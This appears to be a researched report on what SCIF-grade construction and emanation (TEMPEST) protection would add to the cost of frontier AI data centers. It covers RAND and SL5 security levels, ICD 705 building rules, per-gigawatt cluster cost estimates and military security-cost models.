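# Secure-facility costs as a share of capital spending on frontier AI clusters

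## What are a SCIF and emanation protection, and why might an AI cluster need them?

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that a US authority has approved for handling the country's most closely held intelligence. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, describes offices, conference rooms and laboratories that look ordinary except for their strange locks, heavy doors and absence of phones. Some security researchers now want to apply the same building standard to the much larger data centers where companies train and run frontier AI models, the most advanced models of their time. Such a cluster can hold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and cost tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt of power. How much secure construction would add to that cost depends first on the standard's requirements for a building, which are looser than one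 might expect.

### Why a state might steal model weights

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, identifies the weights as the part of a model most worth guarding because they incorporate everything expensive about it, including the data, computing time and improvements in method. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids those costs but still needs chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models process. The thief also escapes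 any monitoring and restrictions the developer had put around the model.

States have reasons beyond saving money to target AI clusters. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), names China and Russia as countries that may want to steal the technology or sabotage AI systems on which armies and industries depend. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) worry most about models that can do AI research on their own, since a state that had one could use it to develop its successors. The size of the model weights helps the defender. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them, and IAPS points out that a file that large is hard to move unnoticed.

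RAND sorts defenses into five security levels according to the attacker each should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 most professional opportunists, SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. SL5 is for the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most highly. RAND's benchmarks first cover leaking signals at SL4, which includes protection against the simplest attempts to exploit them. SL5 adds protection equivalent to what the US government requires for top-secret compartmented intelligence, which implies a SCIF.

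This requirement is only one of many in RAND's SL5, which also calls for a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware and eight independent layers of security. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 as a whole could not yet be achieved. It counted 38 routes by which an attacker might get at model weights, one of which covers all side channels, including leaking signals. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible that route is. Even a flawless building would leave other routes open, such as bribing an employee or tampering with a chip.

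### What makes a room a SCIF

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for SCIFs in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), requires anyone who processes, stores, uses or discusses compartmented intelligence to do so inside an accredited SCIF. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), version 1.5.1, gives the building details.

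The Center treats a SCIF as a closed box whose perimeter includes the walls, floor, ceiling, doors, windows, and every opening for a duct, pipe or conduit. Walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, past any suspended tiles. The standard wall has two layers of ordinary wallboard on the inside of the studs and one on the outside, with sound-absorbing fill between them and sealant along the top and bottom. Where secret material stays out on desks and the site has no outer ring of security, the builder adds steel mesh or a layer of plywood to slow a break-in. Floors and ceilings must match the walls. An existing brick or concrete wall may be used as it is. None of this construction is exotic, but Fisher puts the cost of a compliant area at several times that of normal office space.

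Sound control prevents people outside a SCIF from overhearing conversations inside it. Of the requirements, it has the least obvious use in a server hall, and the Center already waives acoustic rules for spaces where people lock everything away and hold no sensitive discussions.

Openings get more attention than walls do:

- A SCIF has exactly one primary door, with a government-approved deadbolt, a combination lock and an access control device. Emergency exits carry alarms around the clock.
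- Windows should be few. They must not open, and those within 18 feet of the ground need alarms and protection against forced entry.
- A vent larger than 96 square inches needs steel bars or a grille, unless it is less than six inches across in one direction or has suitable metal baffles. Barred vents also need a hatch through which someone can inspect the bars.
- Electrical service should enter at a single point, and utilities serving other spaces should not pass through.

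These details are manageable in a suite of offices. An AI data center takes in far more power and gives off far more heat, so its openings are likely to be harder to design than its walls.

An intrusion alarm is useful only if guards respond in time. The Center allows them 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock secrets in approved safes. For open storage, where material stays accessible in the room, it allows five minutes, or 15 if the site has "security in depth", such as a fenced compound with controlled gates or a building with its own access controls and alarms. Staff cannot lock a running cluster's chips in a safe every night, so the cluster would presumably count as open storage and need a five-minute response unless the site had security in depth.

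A facility becomes a SCIF when it is accredited, which means an official has formally decided that the finished facility meets the standard and may open. That official is the head of an intelligence agency or someone the head appoints. The official approves the design concept, the construction security plan and the final design before construction starts, and can accept an unusual solution if it protects as well as the standard one. The Center prefers US companies using US citizens for design and construction, and it warns buyers of prefabricated SCIFs that a manufacturer's promise of accreditation without modification may be wrong.

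Estimates of how long this takes don't fully agree. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a law firm's note to landlords and contractors, puts accreditation alone at 12 to 18 months. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Both estimates are for leased offices.

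### How equipment leaks signals, and what reduces the leak

Electrical equipment gives off weak electromagnetic fields as the currents inside it change. When those currents carry data, the fields can vary with the data. Emanation protection, which the US government calls TEMPEST, is the set of measures that stop anyone outside the building from learning anything from these fields.

A signal can escape through the air or along metal that leads outside, such as a power line, data cable or pipe. The metal route is the more serious one, according to the trade magazine Power Systems Design, because signals radiated by accident travel poorly over distance. Distance is therefore the simplest protection against them. Most rooms with sensitive equipment have ordinary walls, according to the magazine, and rely on physical security to keep eavesdroppers out of range. A large fenced campus would get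 some of this protection from its size.

If distance doesn't give enough protection, a builder can add RF shielding, which is a continuous conductive enclosure, with treated doors and openings, that weakens radio signals passing through it. The light version in the Center's wall drawings is a layer of foil between the plywood and the wallboard. Heavier versions are purpose-built metal enclosures. A metal pipe crossing either kind of shield may need grounding or a short non-conducting section so that it does not carry signals out.

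Power lines have to cross the boundary, so they get filters. Mains electricity alternates slowly and stray data signals usually change much faster, so a filter that passes only slow changes lets the power in and blocks most of the leak. But a leak slow enough to resemble the power supply also gets through, and a signal can jump through the air past a badly built filter. This kind of filter is useless on all the data cables in an AI cluster, because their legitimate traffic is also fast. Optical fiber helps there because glass does not pick up stray electrical signals.

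The remaining measure is to keep "red" and "black" equipment and wiring apart. Engineers use "red" for whatever carries sensitive information in readable form, and "black" for everything else, including lines that carry only encrypted traffic. Black wiring often runs into the rest of the building and beyond, and could carry a stray red signal there.

Most of these measures go into walls, power feeds and cable routes, so officials want the decision made early. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, advises government agencies to assess the emanation threat as early as possible in a project, because changes always cost more once the system is designed or installed. IAPS makes the same point about data center security in general.

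It is hard to tell how badly AI hardware leaks. IAPS judges that current equipment is probably poorly defended, and says that proprietary designs make it difficult for independent researchers to study. That judgment draws on input from 21 experts, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory measurement. Even a small leak can do damage, because an encryption key is tiny and the right one may decrypt the files that hold the model's weights.

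#### Does a SCIF have to have a shield?

Current rules require radio-frequency (RF) protection only in some SCIFs, which matters a good deal for cost. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center has a specialist, the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, review each set of plans. RF protection is mandatory only when that specialist directs it, for a SCIF that processes information electronically and whose signals would not fade enough before reaching the edge of the space its owners can inspect. A SCIF on a big, well-guarded site may therefore need no shield. Fisher goes further than the rules in describing a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a fully conductive enclosure.

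In October 2025, Stolley and colleagues told contractors to plan for a stricter rule requiring shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors of every SCIF, which they expected would force a complete rebuild of many existing ones. On May 4, 2026, the Center withdrew the requirement that contractors file upgrade plans. Cushman & Wakefield reports that version 1.5.1 still governs, that a revision is coming, and that currently accredited facilities will not be exempt from it. Fisher's article, published that July, still gives the end of 2028 as the deadline for upgrades, but the withdrawal left no uniform date. Anyone pricing a secure cluster "to ICD 705" must therefore either use the current rule or guess what the next one will require.

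### What the SL5 Standard asks of a building

RAND set its top security level, SL5, as a goal but did not specify an architecture for reaching it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, government and data center operators, has made the most direct attempt to turn that goal into requirements. Its *SL5 Standard* is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026 and posted that May. Thiergart and colleagues limited it to measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, so that AI companies could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they decided they needed to. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

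The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is a hardened space where protected information may be present, and any machine with a network path to that information must be inside one. A Black Zone has no such path, though it may be in the same building. The rule covers the room where the weights are stored and the rest of the isolated network, including remote offices from which researchers log in.

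The draft sets apart the Red Zone systems that have direct access to the most sensitive models and calls them "Weight Enclaves". Training and running a model both require that access, so a large part of a cluster's chips could end up in an enclave. Enclave systems that process the protected models need shielded racks in addition to the shielding around the room. The price depends heavily on whether a company could enclose only part of a cluster.

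For construction, Thiergart and colleagues call for "an applicable subset" of ICD 705, chosen according to the threats that concern the owner. A company worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys would need less than one that also wants to prevent sabotage, protect its research methods or contain an AI system acting on its own. Every Red Zone still needs an unbroken enclosure, sound control, intrusion sensors at all entry points and motion detection inside. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. Each entrance has a mantrap, a small vestibule with two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another in.

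The TEMPEST requirements are RF shielding around the Red Zone, dedicated power conditioning, and wired connections for all equipment, with no wireless devices. Designers are to include these in the construction from the start as far as practicable. The draft appears stricter on shielding than the government's current specification, because it requires shielding as a general rule, while the Center lets a specialist judge whether a particular site needs it.

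Traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves the Red Zone, such as over cabling between buildings, must travel through a protected distribution system, even if it is encrypted. This system is hardened conduit with alarms that detect tampering.

In one respect the draft is much softer than ICD 705. A company's chief security officer or site security manager takes the place of the government's accrediting official, so the company certifies itself. However closely such a building followed the drawings, it would not be a SCIF in the legal sense, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification among their open questions. Several of the others bear directly on the building:

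- The TEMPEST zone classification for Red Zones. A zone classification rates how much protection a location already gives, and so how much the building and the equipment have to add.
- The strength of the shielded racks: whether they must meet the National Security Agency's full specification for shielded enclosures or a reduced one.
- The physical separation of a Weight Enclave from everything around it, which could be at the level of a rack, a room or a whole building.
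- The isolation of power, cooling and fire suppression where separate Red Zones share them.

An estimator needs these quantities. Two competent engineers could follow this draft correctly and still arrive at very different costs for the same cluster. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that SL5 may call for an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers, so the base document could change too.

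### Whether anyone has to build this way

No law appears to require a commercial AI company to build its clusters to this standard. ICD 705 applies to intelligence agencies and the facilities they accredit, and it protects compartmented intelligence. A company's model weights are a trade secret, so they fall outside it. If a company took on compartmented intelligence work, the space where it did that work would need accreditation.

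Common voluntary standards for data centers do little to fill the gap. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that the most widely used standards were not designed with AI training in mind. They rarely recommend adequate emanation controls outside classified settings. Operators can treat an AI cluster like any other data center or improvise their own controls, but either way, customers and governments have little basis for comparing sites.

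The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes much of the country's technical security guidance, released an initial public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) in July 2026, with comments open until September 25. Organizations outside government may use it voluntarily. The draft covers the computing environment, including chips, storage, software and networks, and the people and programs that can reach them. It leaves the site perimeter, the building and the power and cooling controls to a separate effort, so it gives no guidance on walls or shielding. A company that wanted to build a secure cluster today would have to rely for those on the incomplete SL5 draft and a government specification written for rooms where people read and talk.

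## What does a frontier AI cluster cost, and where does the money go?

Most recent estimates put a frontier AI cluster at $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. About two-thirds of that pays for IT hardware, meaning servers, chips and network equipment. These figures come from analysts' models, which combine chip prices, permits and interviews. Only a few published loan deals are available to check them against real transactions. The estimates use different units of power, so some look closer together than they are.

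### Server power and total power

The research group Epoch AI tracks large US data centers through satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. IT hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and the other $14 billion covers mechanical and electrical equipment, the building shell and server halls, construction labor and land.

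Server power is the electricity available to the computers. A site also needs electricity for cooling and power conversion, and Epoch puts total facility power at about 1.3 times the IT load. A campus with a one-gigawatt supply therefore holds less than a gigawatt of servers and costs less than $44 billion. Epoch's figure per gigawatt of total facility power is nearer $30 billion. Dividing $44 billion by 1.3 gives about $34 billion, so the lower figure presumably reflects rounding or sites with higher power overheads.

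Calculating a facility-security share requires the same unit for the security premium and the cluster. Mixing units can shift the answer by a third or more.

### Why Bernstein's estimate rose and then fell

In about a year, the brokerage Bernstein has published three estimates of what a cluster costs per gigawatt of total power. They differ mostly because of memory and storage.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports that Bernstein estimated a cost of $35 billion per gigawatt for data centers using Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia AI chips. That is $5.9 million for each rack, a cabinet holding 72 of the chips, with $3.4 million going to the computing hardware and $2.5 million to the buildings, power and cooling that support it. Nvidia's own figure was $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein thought was based on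 more expensive future generations.

*AI Value Chain* (Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) repeats Bernstein's exercise for Vera Rubin, the next generation, and prices a rack at $9.1 million. Each rack draws 220 kilowatts. The paper assumes that racks use 78 percent of a site's power, so each one needs 281 kilowatts of total supply. A gigawatt then supports 3,557 racks, which cost $32.3 billion. The facility adds $15 billion, for a total of $47.3 billion.

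The new chips explain only part of the increase from $35 billion to $47 billion. Rasgon and colleagues also raised their estimate for Blackwell to $40.5 billion, mostly because of storage. In 2025 Bernstein put storage at 1 to 1.5 percent of the total, or at most about half a billion dollars per gigawatt. Its June breakdown includes $832,000 of storage in every Blackwell rack, or $4.9 billion per gigawatt. Flash memory had roughly quadrupled in price, and Bernstein also assumed more of it per rack.

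The other $6.8 billion comes from the switch from Blackwell to Rubin. A Rubin rack costs more than twice as much as a Blackwell rack, but a gigawatt supports fewer of them. Per gigawatt, memory and storage add about $3.8 billion, the main processors $1.6 billion and networking $0.8 billion, based on Bernstein's itemized costs multiplied by the number of racks.

Much of the increase in memory cost was a forecast. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind packaged with the processor, cost about $17 per gigabyte at the time. Rasgon and colleagues expected it to cost $48 in 2027 and assumed that Nvidia would charge its customers $53. They said their rack would cost about $8 million at the older price. That is close to Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million, which Zafar compares with Bernstein's in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

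Bernstein has since reversed much of the increase. In a note dated October 5, it cut its cost estimates to $7.52 million for a Rubin rack and $39.5 billion per gigawatt in total, according to a Chinese newswire article, 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). The analysts lowered their price for high-bandwidth memory from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte before any markup. They also assumed about a quarter as much storage inside the rack and stopped counting external storage as part of it, so some of the drop comes from counting fewer components. They warned that they could soon have to revise the estimates again because of memory prices.

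The choice of chip affects the cost per gigawatt less than one might expect. The October note gives $39 billion per gigawatt for Google's TPU chips, $35.7 billion for AMD's and $34.6 billion for OpenAI's own design. A Google system costs little more than a third as much as a Rubin rack, but it draws much less power, so a one-gigawatt cluster needs 9,783 of them. These comparisons hold power constant and leave out how much computing each design delivers.

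One well-publicized figure, $47 billion per gigawatt, is not independent of Bernstein's estimate. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba) attributes it to Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, along with 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. Those numbers match Bernstein's, including the exact rack count, and *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元* (董) describes Liu as quoting data.

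### Comparing the estimates

An academic estimate falls between Bernstein's two figures for Rubin. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, prices a training campus with 200 megawatts of total power at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. The hardware costs $5.6 billion, the data center itself $2.2 billion, and the grid connection $0.4 billion.

The last column of the table restates each total per gigawatt of IT power. The conversion uses Bernstein's and Van Nieuwerburgh's own ratios of total power to IT power, 1.15 and 1.2 respectively, and treats Epoch's server power as IT power.

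| Estimate, in $ billions per GW | IT hardware | Facility | Total | Facility as share of total | Total per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 (server power) | 30 | 14 | 44 | 32% | 44 |
| Bernstein, late 2025, Blackwell | 20 | 15 | 35 | 42% | 40 |
| Rasgon and colleagues, June 2026, Rubin | 32.3 | 15 | 47.3 | 32% | 54 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | 28 | 13 | 41 | 32% | 49 |
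| Bernstein, October 2026, Rubin | 26.8 | 12.7 | 39.5 | 32% | 45 |

On a common basis, Bernstein's June estimate is about $10 billion higher than Epoch's, though the headline figures differ by $3 billion. Bernstein's October estimate is almost the same as Epoch's.

The estimates differ less on the facility's share of the cost than on the total. Four of the five put that share at 32 percent, although two of those four come from Bernstein. An industry-wide figure is similar. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* describes a shift from an even split between equipment and facilities to 66 percent for equipment and 34 percent for facilities.

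Some banks' totals are higher. Bank of America's range is $49 million to $57 million per megawatt, or $49 billion to $57 billion per gigawatt, according to *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews.

### What the facility cost pays for

Bernstein's October note, as 财联社 reported it, divides the $12.7 billion facility cost per gigawatt into four parts:

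- Land and buildings cost $4.5 billion.
- Electrical equipment costs $3.2 billion.
- Cooling costs $1.8 billion.
- Other mechanical and electrical systems cost $3.2 billion.

The same numbers in millions of dollars give the cost per megawatt. Land and buildings together make up about 11 percent of the cluster's cost, so buildings alone make up less. In June the combined share was 8 percent, because Bernstein had a lower price for land and buildings and a higher total. Most of the ICD 705 rules on walls, doors and windows affect this part of the spending. Emanation protection also affects the power and cooling systems.

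Bernstein's 2025 estimate put generators and turbines at about 6 percent of the total capital cost, transformers at 5 percent, and cooling at 4 percent. Uninterruptible power supplies, which bridge short interruptions, took another 4 percent. At $35 billion per gigawatt, that is about $2.1 billion for generators and turbines, $1.8 billion for transformers, and $1.4 billion each for cooling and uninterruptible power supplies.

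Other estimates of the facility's cost are similar. Data center operators told Rasgon and colleagues that new top-tier sites cost $12 million to $15 million per megawatt. In a March draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh used about $11 million per megawatt, not including the grid connection. *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026) gives the widest range, reporting that companies expect to pay $10 million to $20 million per megawatt for data centers designed for AI.

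All of those are estimates or rules of thumb. Loan deals are better evidence because lenders committed money to particular sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five data centers that will house computers for Anthropic. Their developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1,428 megawatts of IT capacity, or $10.6 million per megawatt. The loans ranged from $7.7 million per megawatt at Abernathy to $13.3 million at River Bend and Meridian Arc.

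Van Nieuwerburgh thinks debt commonly covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost of data center buildings and their power infrastructure. If that held for the five projects, their full cost would be $13 million to $15 million per megawatt, a range that includes Epoch's $14 million. This check is rough, since the projects may have borrowed more or less than usual.

#### Where on-site power plants are counted

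Some AI campuses generate part of their own electricity, and the estimates treat this inconsistently. Epoch AI's separate model of yearly costs assumes the grid supplies all the power. It includes substations but not on-site generation, which Epoch says would probably raise the facility cost. The component list behind Epoch's $44 billion estimate doesn't mention power plants. Van Nieuwerburgh's allowance for power, equivalent to $2 billion per gigawatt, covers substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection.

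Bernstein's 2025 estimate included generators and turbines, but the published summary does not separate backup generators from turbines that would power the site every day. The October breakdown has no line for either. A campus with its own power plant could therefore cost noticeably more than these estimates suggest. The same security premium would then be a smaller share of the total, unless the plant also needed protection.

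### Cost per year

Upfront cost understates the share of spending that goes to chips over time, because chips need replacing much sooner than buildings. Rasgon and colleagues collected the lifespans companies use in their accounts. Google writes off servers over six years, Amazon over five and Meta over four to five. Meta writes off its buildings over 25 to 30 years.

To put both on the same footing, Epoch converts each upfront cost into a level yearly payment, like the payment on a mortgage. It multiplies the cost by a capital recovery factor, which depends on the asset's life in years (n) and on the discount rate (r), the yearly return that investors require:

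capital recovery factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A shorter life or a higher discount rate makes the factor larger. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for facilities. For illustration, a discount rate of 7 percent gives about those values with lives of five and 12 years. Applied to Epoch's $44 billion, the factors give:

| | Upfront cost | Factor | Yearly cost | Share of upfront cost | Share of yearly cost |
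|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT hardware | $30 billion | 0.24 | $7.2 billion | 68% | 80% |
| Facility | $14 billion | 0.13 | $1.8 billion | 32% | 20% |
| Total | $44 billion | | $9.0 billion | | |

The facility accounts for about a third of the upfront cost but a fifth of the yearly cost. The exact total is less reliable than the split. Epoch's own model gives a total of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of IT capacity, including electricity, staff and other running costs, so its hardware and buildings must cost less than the $44 billion used here. The total also depends on how long the IT equipment lasts. Epoch's figure rises to about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

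Secure construction may be even cheaper per year than the facility average, because walls outlast pumps and batteries. At the same 7 percent, a dollar spent on a wall that lasts 25 years costs about nine cents a year, compared with 24 cents for a dollar spent on chips. This assumes that the secure building can house several generations of chips without expensive rework. Rack power went from 132 to 220 kilowatts in one generation, so new cooling pipes and power lines might well have to cross the secure perimeter during those 25 years.

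### Named campuses and yearly spending

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five US campuses to reach about a gigawatt of total power during 2026:

- New Carlisle, which Amazon is building for Anthropic
- Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI
- Microsoft's Fayetteville site
- Meta's Prometheus
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas

At Epoch's typical cost, the first gigawatt of each would come to around $30 billion. Bloomberg Intelligence similarly estimates that a one-gigawatt data center in Abilene could cost more than $30 billion, according to IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026). The most expensive campus in Epoch's database is Microsoft's Fairwater, which Epoch expects to cost over $100 billion when complete.

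Announced prices may leave out the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a price of about $30 billion for Hyperion, a Meta campus of roughly two gigawatts. That is $15 billion per gigawatt, about what the other estimates allow for the facility alone. At his own figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, which includes hardware, the campus would cost about $82 billion. The same security premium would be nearly three times as large a share of the announced $30 billion as of the $82 billion.

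Anthropic's expansion shows the costs of buildings and computing hardware separately, because different lenders are financing each. In addition to the $15.2 billion for buildings, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, according to Epoch AI.

Van Nieuwerburgh finds that combined capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. It is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the five companies' combined cash flow from operations. Some of this pays for things other than AI clusters. Arnold (2026), in *AI data center build advances at full speed*, expected 14 large data center operators to spend close to $750 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs estimates $765 billion of AI investment for the same year, based on forecasts of Nvidia's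 chip sales.

Official statistics cover only a small part of this spending. The US Census Bureau tracks data center construction, which, according to Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?*, had reached $2.4 billion a month by January 2026. That is about $29 billion a year for the structures, without the servers and other hardware inside them.

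## What does secure construction cost, item by item?

Building a data center to SCIF standard might add $230 to $1,230 per square foot, or roughly $0.9 million to $4.9 million per megawatt of IT power. No audited bill for such a building appears to be public, so this range combines a 2012 Army cost model with the 2025 budget for a large intelligence building. The added cost depends mostly on whether the building needs RF shielding and how closely guards have to watch the builders.

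### The Army's price model

The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) has the most detailed official prices. The bulletin expired in 2014 and follows an older version of the SCIF specification, but it is still useful because it separates the price of security from the price of the building.

A planner starts with the price per square foot of an ordinary government office building, adjusted for the project's location, size and date. The planner then adds up factors for the SCIF's size, the threat, shielding, location and labor:

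premium per square foot = ordinary office price × sum of the factors

There is one set of factors for construction and another for security administration, meaning the people who plan the site's security and watch the work. For a site in the United States, the factors are:

| Choice | Construction | Security administration |
|---|---|---|
| SCIF under 5,000 square feet | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| SCIF of 5,000 to 50,000 square feet | 0.40 | 0.30 |
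| SCIF of 50,000 square feet or more | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Low or medium technical threat | 0 | 0.50 |
| High threat, building not very vulnerable | 0 | 0.70 |
| Critical or high threat, or a very vulnerable building | 0 | 0.90 |
| Sound control but no RF shielding | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| RF shielding | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| US labor | 0.10 | 0 |

The bulletin's worked example is a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside a brigade headquarters, with no shielding and a low or medium threat. The ordinary office price is $252.40 per square foot. Construction factors totaling 0.80 add $202 to that price, and security factors totaling 0.90 add $227 for security administration. The premium is therefore $429 per square foot, or $3.2 million for the whole SCIF, and more than half of it pays for planning and supervision.

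These figures are premiums, which the planner adds to the ordinary price of the headquarters. Contractors usually quote a full price that includes the ordinary building. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a trade article in Area Development, gives an industry range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for a complete SCIF. Adding that to the price of a data center would count the floor, roof and lighting twice.

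In the Army model, the full price of a SCIF is between 2.5 and 4.2 times the price of an ordinary office. The lower figure is for a large, unshielded SCIF facing a low threat, and the higher for a small, shielded SCIF facing the highest threat. Fisher's estimate of several times the cost of normal office space fits within this range.

Military planners use the US Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* for current prices of ordinary buildings. The guide was long numbered UFC 3-701-01 and is now a non-mandatory supplement. The June edition (DoD, 2026) averages at least three recent contracts for each type of building and adjusts them to October 2025 prices. It covers only commonly built types, and its prices may not apply directly to a building with unusual requirements. The prices include the conduits and racks for an intrusion alarm, but not the alarm's installation, antiterrorism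 features above the minimum, or the first stage of wiring for electronic security. Planners have to price those separately, along with design, contingency and supervision.

### Walls, sound control and shielding

DoD's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (UFC 4-010-05, 2023) is the standard military builders follow for SCIFs. It has separate requirements for walls, ceilings, doors, ducts, alarms, cabling and TEMPEST. The Army's prices are much less detailed. In the worked example, the size factor adds $101 per square foot, which presumably covers the reinforced enclosure and its doors. Sound control adds $76 and the US labor factor adds $25.

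Building a data hall might not require all of that $76. *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, a set of building rules for SL5 sites, calls for Sound Group 3 or 4, which means people outside can't understand loud speech from inside. Group 4 corresponds to a rating of STC 50. According to an article in the building magazine gb&d, that is already the typical target where a noisy server room adjoins offices, so some data centers would include much of the sound control anyway.

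Shielding is the most expensive construction item. It raises the model's factor from 0.30 to 1.00, which adds $177 per square foot of floor at the example's office price. This price presumably includes the treated doors, vents and filters as well as the metal on the walls.

Builders would normally measure the shield by its surface area. If the 7,500-square-foot SCIF were a square room with 12-foot walls, it would have about 19,000 square feet of walls, floor and ceiling. The extra $177 per square foot of floor would then come to about $70 per square foot of shield, in 2012 prices. A bigger room doesn't save much per square foot of floor, because a single-story hall needs at least two square feet of shield for every square foot of floor.

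The model uses a single factor for all shielding, whether it is foil or a welded steel box. *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle*, an article by the contractor Adamo Security, describes foil in the walls as very common. Foil is presumably much cheaper than welded steel, but the model can't show by how much.

The performance target also affects the price. *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a guide from the contractor DAVIS Construction, uses a target of 40 decibels, which lets through one ten-thousandth of a signal's power. The military's standard contract specification for RF shielding was still under development as of October 2024, according to slides from NAVFAC Far East (2024), a regional office of the Navy's construction command. Without a standard specification, two bids for a "shielded" building may be for different products.

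### Doors, vents, pipes and power lines

Neither the Army model nor the military budgets discussed below price individual openings. Doors and vents are naturally priced per opening, while a power filter's price depends on how much current it has to carry.

A shielded door has to seal all the way around and still open easily. gb&d, drawing on the manufacturer AMBICO, describes doors with ratings such as 40 decibels at one gigahertz. Data centers also need wide openings to move equipment in and out. Earlier double doors had a center post that took hours to remove and could damage the seals. AMBICO now makes a pair with the seal attached to one of the doors, so both can open at once. The company has had many requests for such doors from data center clients, which is some evidence that commercial operators already buy parts of a shielded building.

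Air has to pass through the shield while radio waves stay inside. The usual solution is a waveguide vent, a panel of narrow metal tubes. A tube one centimeter across blocks radio waves below about 17 gigahertz, and a longer tube weakens them further. Optical fiber can also pass through the shield in a narrow metal tube.

Coolant pipes are harder to shield. Water inside a tube lowers its blocking frequency to about a ninth of its value with air, so the tube must be much narrower to block the same frequencies. A wide coolant pipe may need a section that splits the flow among many narrow tubes, which slow the water. An office SCIF has only a few small pipes, so its price is of little use for estimating this cost.

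Adamo Security warns that some contractors start building before the TEMPEST specialist has approved the design. If the specialist then asks for waveguides in the ventilation system, the project may need a complete redesign. The risk is probably greater in a data center because cooling determines much of the layout.

### Alarms, access control and protected cabling

Three recent military budgets show what electronic and site security costs. The most useful one here is in the National Security Agency's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025). The agency is building a 760,000-square-foot operations building at Fort Meade, Maryland, all of it to SCIF standard, and budgets $27.9 million for antiterrorism and force protection, or $37 per square foot. The features it describes under that heading include access control, intrusion detection, fencing, bollards, protection against collapse,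 and "architectural shielding," which may or may not mean RF shielding.

The Missile Defense Agency's *FY 2026 Military Construction Project Summary by Location* (2025) lists $1.64 million for security infrastructure and $600,000 for security equipment at a 57,000-square-foot missile defense command center on Guam. Together these come to $39 per square foot, at Guam's very high construction prices. A companion project budgets $9.6 million for security infrastructure at one radar site and one launcher site, which have hardly any floor area. These costs depend on the site and its entrances as well as the floor area.

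A small building can cost much more per square foot to secure. Washington Headquarters Services' *Military Construction Defense-Wide Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) lists $1.7 million of security equipment for a 15,320-square-foot support building at Raven Rock, a military command complex. That is $111 per square foot. Military planners can also budget by zone with the spreadsheet that WBDG's *ESS Budget Estimator User's Manual* (2022) explains.

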